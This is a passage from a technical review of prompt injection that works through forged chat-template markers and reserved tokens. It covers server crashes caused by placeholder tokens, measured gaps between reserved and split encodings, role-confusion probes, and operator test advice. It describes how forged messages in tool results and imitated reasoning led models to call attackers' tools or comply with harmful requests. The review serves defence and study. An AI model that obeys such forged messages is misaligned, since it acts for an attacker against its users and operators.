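An operator who wants to try this should first put the safety text in the system message, where reviewers can see it in the conversation log. Moving it into the template makes sense if several applications share a server and the operator can't rely on each one to include it.

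### Ordinary text that crashes the server

Reserved tokens can also disrupt a server even when its template is sound. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that text-only requests that spelled out certain reserved tokens could crash several inference servers. Their examples used image and video placeholders with no matching files.

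The vLLM flaw that MITRE and OSV recorded in 2026 belongs to this work, and Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits the two speakers. vLLM and Ollama each crashed after a single request. On NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one request left the server in a faulty state and another then crashed the process on the graphics card. The abstract of the Black Hat talk lists further affected software and cloud services. The speakers' slides give these responses from developers:

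| Software or company | Response at the time of the talk |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang | None |
| TensorRT-LLM | None |
| Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference | None |
| Ollama | None |
| MLX | Not a vulnerability |
| Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft (cloud services) | Fixed |
| Meta | Users can only disrupt their own service |

For vLLM, operators should go by OSV's record, which puts the fix in version 0.20.0, instead of the slides.

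The confirmed damage is mainly loss of service. On a shared server, one person's request can cause a crash that interrupts everyone else's requests, and Corgea notes that in some deployments the crashed process stays down until somebody restarts it by hand. The speakers also built an automated tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations. It found none, but they tested without access to the servers' code and called for deeper research.

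The speakers advise sanitising reserved tokens in user input. They found that almost no open models turned on Hugging Face's built-in protection, and that inference servers wouldn't start with it on. Encoding untrusted text separately avoids that problem. A server should also count the image and video placeholders in each prompt and reject the request if the count doesn't match the attached files. That check works even when a placeholder gets past the encoder, and the sender gets an error message while other users' requests continue.

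## Measuring what a reserved token adds to a forged message

Encoding untrusted text separately keeps forged markers from becoming reserved ids, but the model still receives the markers as ordinary text. The benefit of separate encoding therefore depends on how much of an attack's success comes from the reserved ids rather than the text.

The early attack studies couldn't separate the effect of reserved ids from the effect of the same markers read as ordinary text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared a plain-text injection with the same instruction wrapped in an imitation of the target model's chat template. Averaged over six open-weight models, the plain injection succeeded in 5.18% of AgentDojo cases and the imitation in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the plain injection succeeded in 15.13% of cases and the imitation in 45.90%. The team sent its prompts through hosted services, so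 it couldn't see whether the markers reached the models as reserved ids or as ordinary text.

The team also tried writing the markers in look-alike Unicode characters. On a large Qwen3 model, this cut the attack's success rate on AgentDojo from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as plain-text injection. But the look-alikes change both the text and the token ids, so either change could have caused the drop.

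### Same text, different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the ids. They ran open-weight models on their own server and supplied the prompts as token ids, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow. In each case, a tool result contained a forged system message with the attacker's instruction. The team encoded it in several ways:

| Condition | What the model receives |
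|---|---|
| Reserved | The forged markers as reserved ids, as on an unprotected server |
| Split | The same text, with the forged markers in split encoding |
| Matched | The same text and the same reserved ids, with ordinary words in the tool result broken into extra tokens until the prompt is as long as in Split |
| Plaintext | The same instruction, with role labels in plain words instead of markers |

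Reserved, Split and Matched all decode to identical text. Matched is there because split encoding does two things at once: it removes the reserved ids and makes the prompt a little longer. Since Split and Matched have the same length, only the ids can explain a difference in how often the attack works. That difference is the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success rate under Matched − attack success rate under Split

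For example, Llama-3.1-8B called the attacker's harmful tool in 97.8% of cases under Matched and 39.7% under Split. The identity gap is the difference, about 58 percentage points.

Breaking up ordinary words might itself make the injected instruction harder for the model to process, which would lower success under Matched and understate the gap. The effect is probably minor, because chat models still perform well on text with unusual splits. Zhan and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly split text.

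### Results for four model families

The team ran 400 InjecAgent cases of each attack type on each model. The types are "direct harm", in which the injected instruction is to call a harmful tool, and "data stealing". The table gives attack success rates in percent and the identity gap, calculated from the unrounded rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Attack type | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
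|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
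| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

Every gap except the one for Qwen3-8B on data stealing was statistically significant in every run. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, split encoding cut the attack's success rate by at least half, but 11% to 49% of attacks still worked.

Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS obeyed forged messages with split markers less often than those with plain role labels, so imitating the template without its reserved token ids gave the attacker no advantage on these models. In direct-harm cases, GLM-4.5 almost never obeyed messages with plain role labels but did obey some with split markers, so the markers' text still had some effect.

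### Why the gap is small on Qwen3-8B

On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect comes from the text of the markers. Split markers succeeded in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4% for plain labels. The exact spelling mattered too. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged, reduced success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on every other model.

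Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. In an experiment that ran the model with and without reasoning, the identity gap on direct harm was 8.8 points with reasoning and 49.8 points without it. Switching reasoning off barely changed success under Matched (from 83.5% to 85.5%) but reduced it under Split from 74.7% to 35.7%. The share of Split replies with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. The model could still call tools without reasoning, since it kept doing so when the markers had their reserved ids.

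Zhan and colleagues conclude that a reserved marker takes effect directly, whereas the model has to work out from a split marker's text that a new message has begun. Other results fit this explanation. Without reasoning, the gap between reserved and split markers grew from 0.4 to 26.2 points for data stealing on Qwen3-8B, and from 17.6 to 34.7 points for direct harm on Qwen3-32B. The gap on GLM-4.5 changed by only 2 to 4 points, because split markers already rarely worked on that model.

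Reasoning therefore helped the model act on the forgery instead of noticing it. An operator should measure the identity gap with the reasoning setting that the deployed agent will use, since a test without reasoning would greatly overstate the benefit of split encoding on Qwen3-8B. Operators who switch reasoning off still need to protect the ids, because even without reasoning the attack succeeded in 86.8% of cases when the markers kept their ids. The experiment did not measure how much worse the agent would do its ordinary work without reasoning.

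### Checking the extra tokens

The Reserved and Matched columns differ by at most 1.7 points, so a slightly longer prompt hardly affects the attack. The position of the extra tokens could still matter, because Matched usually adds them about 25 tokens before the first marker, while Split changes the marker itself.

The team therefore tested two more versions of Matched, one that broke up the ordinary words just before a marker and one that broke up the words just after it. The first changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. The second lowered the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1, where the gap was still 44 points on direct harm and 46 on data stealing.

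Splitting the marker differently changes the size of the gap but not its direction. When the team split markers into single characters instead of the tokenizer's usual pieces, the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B rose to 54 points. On Llama-3.1, however, the same change raised the attack's success rate by 11.4 points compared with the usual split, so finer splitting doesn't always weaken the attack.

The measurement is noisy even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs, because the server groups requests differently each time, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. Replies cut off by the length limit count as failed attacks, so a tight limit can distort the gap. Seed-OSS needed a limit of 4,096 tokens because a limit of 1,536 cut off 11.8% of its replies under Reserved.

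Large gaps easily held up under these checks. On Llama-3.1, the gap was 55.0 points with a second inference program and 55.2 with vLLM on the same cases. The small gap on Qwen3-8B was harder to establish. It was significant in every run for only one of three samples of 400 direct-harm cases, so the team ran all 510 cases and found a gap of 7.1 points, which was significant in every run.

### The study that found no effect

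An earlier test on Qwen3-8B had suggested that token ids hardly matter. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split role markers into single characters and found that the probability of the target tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on a tag-like structure rather than on particular special tokens.

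Zhan and colleagues trace the disagreement to the measure, a probability already so close to 100% that it had little room to fall. Deng and colleagues had also selected cases in which the forged template worked and a plain injection failed. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same selection and a similar measure to their own data, they got almost the same result for Qwen3-8B, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. But for Llama-3.1, the probability fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

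Yet when Qwen3-8B wrote complete replies, the same split lowered attack success by 54 points. The probability measure likely misses this drop because Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening of a tool call and recorded which tool the model would name next. The model therefore had to choose a tool even when it would otherwise have made no call.

The reconstruction isn't exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, and they used an optimised template that Zhan and colleagues did not test. Still, a score that stays near 100% can't show that the ids are irrelevant. Deng and colleagues were right that text matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, where markers keep most of their effect when they are split in the tokenizer's usual way.

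### The vector behind the id

To find out whether a marker's embedding vector explains the gap, Zhan and colleagues left every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases on two models, with these success rates in percent:

| Vector at each forged marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| That of another reserved token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
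| That of one selected ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| The average of the marker's split tokens | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| *Split encoding, for comparison* | 78.2 | 39.8 |

The attack worked about as well with the vector of a different reserved token, which was the end-of-document token on Qwen3-8B and a marker for built-in tool calls on Llama-3.1. This is another reason to keep every trained reserved token out of untrusted text, including those that don't open messages.

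Llama-3.1 also responded fully to the vector of an ordinary token, so the effect isn't exclusive to reserved tokens. The average of the split tokens' vectors had a much weaker effect. The results for Qwen3-8B are less informative because the gap there was small to begin with. The test explains the attack, but an attacker who can only send text can't replace vectors like this.

The models seem to respond mainly to the sign that a new message has begun, rather than to who sent it. When the team changed the forged role from "system" to "user", the gap changed by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. On GLM-4.5, however, the direct-harm gap fell from 59.0 to 34.1 points.

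Genuine message boundaries also affect which instruction a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave 14 open-weight models two conflicting instructions. The models usually followed the first when both were in one message, but Qwen models often followed the second when they were in separate messages.

### How instruction tuning changes the response

Models seem to learn this signal in post-training, when reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Base models don't end their replies properly, so the team compared logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

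For each prompt, they subtracted the score of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool. The identity gap in logits is this difference under Matched minus the same difference under Split. A positive gap means that the attacker's tool scores higher relative to the user's tool with reserved markers than with split ones.

| Model | Gap in the base version | Gap in the instruction-tuned version |
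|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

The gap moved towards the reserved markers in all three pairs. However, its size in logits is a poor predictor of attack success. Seed-OSS has the smallest logit gap of the tuned models here, but its gap in attack success on direct harm was nearly 59 points. One possible reason is that the team used Qwen's tool-call opening for every model, including Seed-OSS, which has a different format.

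Other work on base models also suggests that reserved markers get their meaning in post-training. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a model whose vectors for the chat markers are exactly zero until instruction tuning. The base model can't tell where the user's message ends, so it writes out role labels as text and repeats them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when given prompts in the chat format.

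### Smaller gaps on complete agent tasks

On AgentDojo, where an attack has to achieve its goal over a whole task, Zhan and colleagues found identity gaps of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 combinations of user task and attacker task. They then ran a second set of 224 combinations with two more models:

| Model | Environment | Matched (%) | Split (%) | Identity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
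| Qwen3-8B | Banking | 23.6 | 18.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Slack | 42.0 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Travel | 30.2 | 4.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Banking | 21.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Slack | 26.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Travel | 17.3 | 1.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Banking | 19.1 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Banking | 22.1 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Slack | 18.0 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Travel | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

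All ten gaps are positive, and six were significant in every run. They are smaller than most of the InjecAgent gaps, partly because these attacks often failed even with reserved ids. Split encoding still had a large relative effect in most rows. In the banking tasks on Llama-3.1, for example, it cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds, and the agent completed the user's own task about as often, in 24.0% of cases with split encoding compared with 26.6% under Reserved.

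These experiments used exact copies of the real markers. In InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, an attacker free to vary the markers regained most of the success that the defence had removed, coming within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended rate. The identity gap therefore measures protection against an attacker who copies the published template, and it should not be used to predict the success of one who adapts to the defence.

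### Other payloads

A different forged message can change the result considerably. Zhan and colleagues tried two more messages, both with the same reserved markers in a different order. On Llama-3.1, the gaps were 54.6 and 61.5 points, close to the original. On Qwen3-8B, one message produced a gap of 18.8 points and the other produced none, because that attack succeeded in about 94% of cases under every encoding.

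Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, made a similar comparison on five models in a different setting. The injected text was part of the material in the user's message that the model was supposed to classify or answer questions about, and the attack succeeded if the model printed a certain string. Without any markers, the injection worked in 62.4% of cases. Forging a new user message with markers written in ordinary tokens raised this by about 30 points, to 92.8%, and using reserved ids instead added about 7 more, for a total of 99.9%.

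This is consistent with the larger gaps on InjecAgent. Four of the five models already followed the split version in at least 97% of cases, so the ids could add at most three percentage points for those models. The untrusted text was also already in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, so the attacker needed a false boundary less.

The reserved ids mattered more when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this warning cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1%, but a forged message with reserved ids still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Split encoding lowered that rate to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, split encoding lowered it from 99.0% to 23.3%. An operator who relies on a warning in the prompt has good reason to add split encoding, because a forged boundary can bypass the warning. On gpt-oss-20b, neither the warning nor split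 encoding stopped the attack.

Split encoding can also make a forged message more likely to succeed. When Yang and colleagues forged a system message without the added warning, removing the reserved ids raised average success from 46.9% to 68.0%. They point out that the forged text then stays inside the user's message, which the model is about to answer. An average over one kind of forged message can hide such a reversal, so operators should test several kinds.

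### Models trained against injection, and hosted models

Zhan and colleagues did not test models trained specifically to resist injection. On such models, their method could show whether training had weakened the response to reserved markers or only to suspicious text. Yang and colleagues included two models designed to represent instructions and data differently. In one, forged messages succeeded at most 0.3% of the time with either encoding. In the other, split encoding cut the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. A gap measured on an ordinary model therefore doesn't carry over to one with this kind of training.

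An outside tester can't measure the identity gap for hosted models, because the provider controls the token ids. Imitating a template can still work, and in experiments by Chang and colleagues it raised attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to as much as 40.1%. Edelman and colleagues argue that split encoding would not be enough for hosted models, because current ones still mistake forged markers for real ones when the markers arrive as ordinary text.

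## Testing whether the model reads roles from the markers

Split encoding satisfies the first condition of the boundary, but it can't guarantee the second, which is that the model takes roles from reserved ids alone. Researchers test the second condition by measuring a model's activations as it reads a conversation, or by giving the model misleading text and observing its response.

### Measuring the role signal inside a model

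Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for information about roles inside open-weight models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities. If a probe can predict from the hidden states whether a token belongs to a user message or a tool result, the hidden states contain that information.

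In ordinary conversations, user messages have user markers and also sound like user messages, so a probe trained on them could learn either cue. To avoid this, the team took 250 passages of web text and put each one between the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn only what the markers changed.

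The team then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, under three conditions. The score is the average probability that the probe assigned to the "reasoning" role for the text the model had written as its reasoning.

| Markers in the conversation | Reasoning score |
|---|---:|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| One pair of user markers around everything | 85% |

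With correct markers, the probe gave the user's messages a reasoning score of 3% and the model's answers 5%, so it worked on real dialogue. But it gave almost the same result when the markers were missing or false. Reasoning text inside false user markers had a user score of 2%.

A larger test on four models placed 200 whole conversations between tool markers to imitate the usual situation in prompt injection. The table shows the scores for the text users had written.

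| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points between tool markers. It would have dropped to about zero if the markers determined the role. Answers written by the models kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% in the same position.

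### Does style outweigh the markers?

Ye and colleagues conclude that it does, and that prompt injection works because text that sounds like a role inherits the authority of that role. They support this with two experiments on behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers added invented reasoning to harmful requests, imitating the style of the target model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models that normally refused nearly all such requests complied in about 60% of cases. When another model reworded the invented reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the argument, compliance fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording also lowered the text's reasoning score on gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29%. Replacing just one characteristic two-word phrase reduced the success rate on that model by 19 points.

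In the other experiment, the team hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. Some stated in plain words who had written the command, and others imitated the chat formats of other models. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The user score still predicted success after the team controlled for the role the framing declared.

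This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to attacks. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this signal to decide whom to obey, because the team changed the text and not the signal. A probe can accurately read a difference from numbers that have little influence on the outcome, as Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They probed Llama-3.1-8B for whether it would follow the system message or the user, then added the directions they found to the model's hidden states. On a small set of conflicts, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four other directions raised it to 53%.

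The false-marker test is also a harder test of the markers than most real conversations, because it encloses a whole dialogue in one pair of markers with no other boundaries inside. Chat training data rarely contains anything like this, so it does little to teach the model that the outer markers should override role cues in the text between them.

Cues other than style also compete with the markers. In a further test on gpt-oss-20b, the system score depended mainly on position. Unmarked text at the start of the sequence scored almost 100% for "system", while a correctly marked system message that began at token 100 scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues count position and declared roles among the cues an attacker can imitate.

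Style can't explain the large identity gaps that Zhan and colleagues found, because the prompts they compared contain exactly the same text. The two findings are consistent if a reserved marker is a strong cue nearby but a weak one farther away, though neither study varied the distance. The safe conclusion is that, in four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, other cues can change the role signal even when reserved markers are present.

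### How often models obey a forged user

Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They placed forged user messages in tool results and encoded all the injected text as ordinary tokens, so a model that relied on reserved markers to identify roles would have ignored every forgery.

For each model, they drew over a hundred task pairs from AgentDojo's workspace environment, which covers office work. Each pair had a user task and an attacker task. In the control runs, the real user asked for the attacker's task after the user task was done. In the injection runs, the request appeared only inside a tool result. The ratio in the table below is the injection rate divided by the control rate.

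The team also built a simpler test with 24 tasks in five settings, such as email and calendars. Each episode needs one tool call to fetch information and a second to act on it. The user's task and the attacker's task come from the same pool, so the attacker's requests are no stranger than the user's. Every task ends in a specific action, so the test can distinguish a model that resisted the injection from one that simply failed. Without injections, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time.

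| Model | AgentDojo, injected | AgentDojo, real user asks | Ratio | Simpler test, injected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
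| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error, and the team doubts that the model really favors injected instructions over the user's. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more than a quarter of the attacks in the simpler test but hardly any in AgentDojo.

The attacker in these tests has more freedom than in many real systems, because the team let the attacker insert any text into a tool result and did not escape any characters. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, a text format for structured data, which changes some characters and line breaks. These rates are therefore not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores.

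The team repeated the test with such formats on two models. With YAML, the ratio was 86.6% for GPT-5.4, and the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, in which quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can therefore stop a particular forgery on a model in one structured format without protecting that model in another.

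AgentDojo's runner is also vulnerable, because an attack on it can succeed before the agent does anything. Edelman and colleagues found this was possible for over 60% of task pairs and left such attacks out of their results. Anyone who uses the benchmark to compare models should check that the attacks they count reached the model.

### Separating content from structure

A forged user message usually imitates both the look of a message boundary and the way users write. To separate these cues, Edelman and colleagues gave each model a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the scores the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" with the true answer. Answering requires no tool use or judgement about harm, so a wrong answer can't come from a refusal or a failed task.

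They used two kinds of misleading conversation:

- **Misleading content.** The text of several consecutive messages, from different roles, stands inside one real message with no markers between the parts. A model that judges by content will assign some parts to the wrong role.
- **Fake structure.** Random web text fills every message, so the content gives no clue to the sender. Forged markers in ordinary tokens divide one message into what look like several. A model that accepts these markers will give the wrong answer.

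Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong about misleading content but failed on fake structure. This limits the claim that models identify roles by style, because Gemini mostly ignored style and still accepted forged markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure, and Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time on both.

The comparison between the two cues is less exact than these results suggest. For fake structure, the team tried several kinds of forged marker on each model and reported the most effective one, which raises the error rate for that cue. The models' answers also depended on the question's wording. Models strong on one cue appeared to be weak on the other, but the authors warn against reading much into this pattern. A model may also use different cues when it answers a question about a conversation than when it acts as an agent.

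### Training against one cue can shift reliance to the other

Developers already train models to ignore instructions in tool results. Edelman and colleagues built a toy model to see how such training affects the way a model tracks roles. The toy model is a two-layer transformer whose conversations consist of made-up tokens. User messages draw their tokens from one probability distribution and tool results from another, and the two distributions stand in for two writing styles. The model's reply should follow one distribution after a user message and a different one after a tool result, so the reply shows which role the model assigned to the preceding message.

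The training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** In 90% of conversations, nothing separates the messages. In the other 10%, labels in ordinary tokens do, like the written dialogues found on the web.
2. **Instruction tuning.** Every conversation uses reserved markers, and content always matches the role.
3. **Adversarial training.** In half the conversations, some messages have the true role's markers but the other role's style. The correct reply follows the markers.

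The forged markers in the tests were the ordinary-token labels from pretraining.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Other role's style, no forged markers | Wrong | Correct |
| Forged markers, true role's style | Correct | Wrong |
| Forged markers and other role's style | Wrong | Still mostly wrong |

After instruction tuning, the model attended mostly to nearby content. After adversarial training, it attended to the latest role word that appeared to be at the start of a message, whether the marker before it was real or forged. The team trained 64 copies from different random starts and found similar results with three layers.

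The second and third stages didn't penalise this shortcut, because their conversations contained no forged markers. As in the team's two-layer proof, such data doesn't favour trusting only reserved markers over this shortcut.

A toy model with made-up tokens can't show that commercial models went through the same change. The team therefore fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on the attribution question, one with misleading content and one with forged markers. The tests used forgeries and question wordings that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

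| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal conversation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forged markers in Qwen's format | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each version learned to handle new examples of the kind of forgery it was trained on, but almost nothing carried over to the other kind. Training on misleading content had no effect on forged markers in Qwen's own format, which an attacker would be most likely to copy. In the toy model, the same kind of training made forged markers more effective, but the original Qwen model already failed every test with them and couldn't get worse.

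Someone choosing a model therefore can't infer much from a good score on a benchmark of plainly worded injections about how well the model resists forged message boundaries. The vendor's results should cover both kinds of attack.

### When two genuine messages disagree

Models also vary in how much weight they give to real role markers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction from each pair in the system message and the other in the user message. As a control, they put both in the user message. The difference between the two set-ups shows how much weight a model gives to the system role.

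The system role raised obedience to the instruction by 45 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B and by 20 on gpt-oss-20b. It lowered obedience by 29 and 26 points on two Llama models and by 15 on Qwen2.5-7B. It had almost no effect on Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no system role. All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the instructions weren't too hard.

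*Position, Role or Label?* kept the wording of each instruction fixed and moved it between roles and positions. One comparison was between an operator's policy in the real system message and the same text, labeled "operator", at the start of a user message. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the real system message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points and appeared with reasoning on or off.

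The comparison has a confound, so that result does not establish that operators should avoid the system role. The templates of all these models write the tool definitions into the system or developer message, so the policy was next to them in one version and after them in the other. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the drop disappeared on every model, and the real role helped by 11 to 14 points on gpt-oss.

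Training probably matters here. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages. When instructions conflicted, gpt-oss-20b followed the policy placed first 63% of the time and gpt-oss-120b did so 76% of the time, compared with 6% to 17% for Qwen 3 models. These shares exclude replies that followed neither instruction. Including them lowers the shares to 35% for gpt-oss-20b and 51% for gpt-oss-120b.

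All 14 models responded to real message boundaries. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time. Putting them in separate messages reduced that share by 20 to 61 percentage points.

Even a change of language can act as a boundary. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 points, far too small to serve as a defence.

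Tests with genuine messages alone can't prove role confusion, because a model may identify both senders correctly and still follow the wrong one. Ye and colleagues offer some evidence that misreading roles contributes to this failure. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score helped predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The prediction reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the outcome depended on something else.

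### Reconciling the evidence on split encoding

Zhan and colleagues found that split encoding removed most of a forged message's success on three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues used only ordinary tokens and still impersonated the user in nearly every episode of their simpler test. These results don't directly contradict each other, because an identity gap measures how much reserved ids add to an attack's success, while the simpler test measures how often an attack succeeds without them. But the success rates under split encoding differ widely, from 11% to 49% on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS to over 95% on most of the commercial models.

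The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight Qwen3, Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS | Mainly commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models |
| Forged role | Usually system | User |
| Forged content | One fixed block per model family, with a benchmark's attack instruction | An imitated exchange that leads up to a new user request |
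| Scoring | Share of all cases in which the model calls the attacker's tool | On AgentDojo, success relative to the same request from the real user |

Injections that use text alone can work on open models as well as commercial ones. While preparing data for another experiment, Edelman and colleagues ran 6,762 injected episodes of their simpler test on two open-weight models, with eight tries per episode. By the lenient measure of at least one success in eight tries, the injection worked in 96% of episodes on Qwen3.5-27B and 54% on Gemma 4 31B. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B also obeyed most forged messages with split markers, mainly when it reasoned before acting. Better reasoning may help a model work out what an imitated boundary is meant to signal, though neither study tested this on commercial models.

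Changing the forged role from system to user raised the success rate with split markers from 11.4% to 35.8% on GLM-4.5. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, the identity gap stayed about the same, so the choice of role can't account for the whole discrepancy.

**Forged content.** One of Zhan and colleagues' extra blocks puts a short assistant message before the forged user message, which makes it closer to the block in the other study. This block worked equally well on Qwen3-8B under every encoding. On Llama-3.1, all of its attacks succeeded with reserved ids but only 45.4% did with split markers, not much more than the 39.6% for the original block. More convincing content can therefore make the ids irrelevant on one model but not on another.

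Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected AgentDojo tasks and 28.6% of the same tasks when its real user requested them, so the low injection rate reflects what the model was willing or able to do for anyone. It therefore isn't evidence that Opus 5 resists injection better than Llama-3.1, which had a 39.7% rate with split markers on InjecAgent. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how often their models carried out the same tasks for a real user. Their identity gaps are still valid, since both encodings contain the same request, but their success rates can't show how close a forged message came to having a real user's authority.

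Both studies tested attacks in AgentDojo's workspace environment. Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 10% succeeded on the Qwen3 models they tested, even with reserved ids. In the other study, 22% to 62% succeeded without reserved ids. The studies used different forgeries and models and treated special characters differently, so the higher success rate can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

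Reserved ids are most plausibly one of several cues that models use to identify roles. Split encoding removes that cue, so it stops many attacks on models that depend on it but few on models that can infer the forged role from the remaining text. A direct test would run the same forged user messages on the same models with both encodings, and compare each compliance rate with the rate for real user requests. Only the providers can run this test on commercial models.

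### A test for a deployed model

An operator can measure how much success remains in their own system without access to the model's internal numbers. The results above suggest this procedure:

1. Choose harmless tasks that the model reliably completes, and use the same pool for the user's requests and the injected ones.
2. Run each injected request as a real user message first. This gives the control rate.
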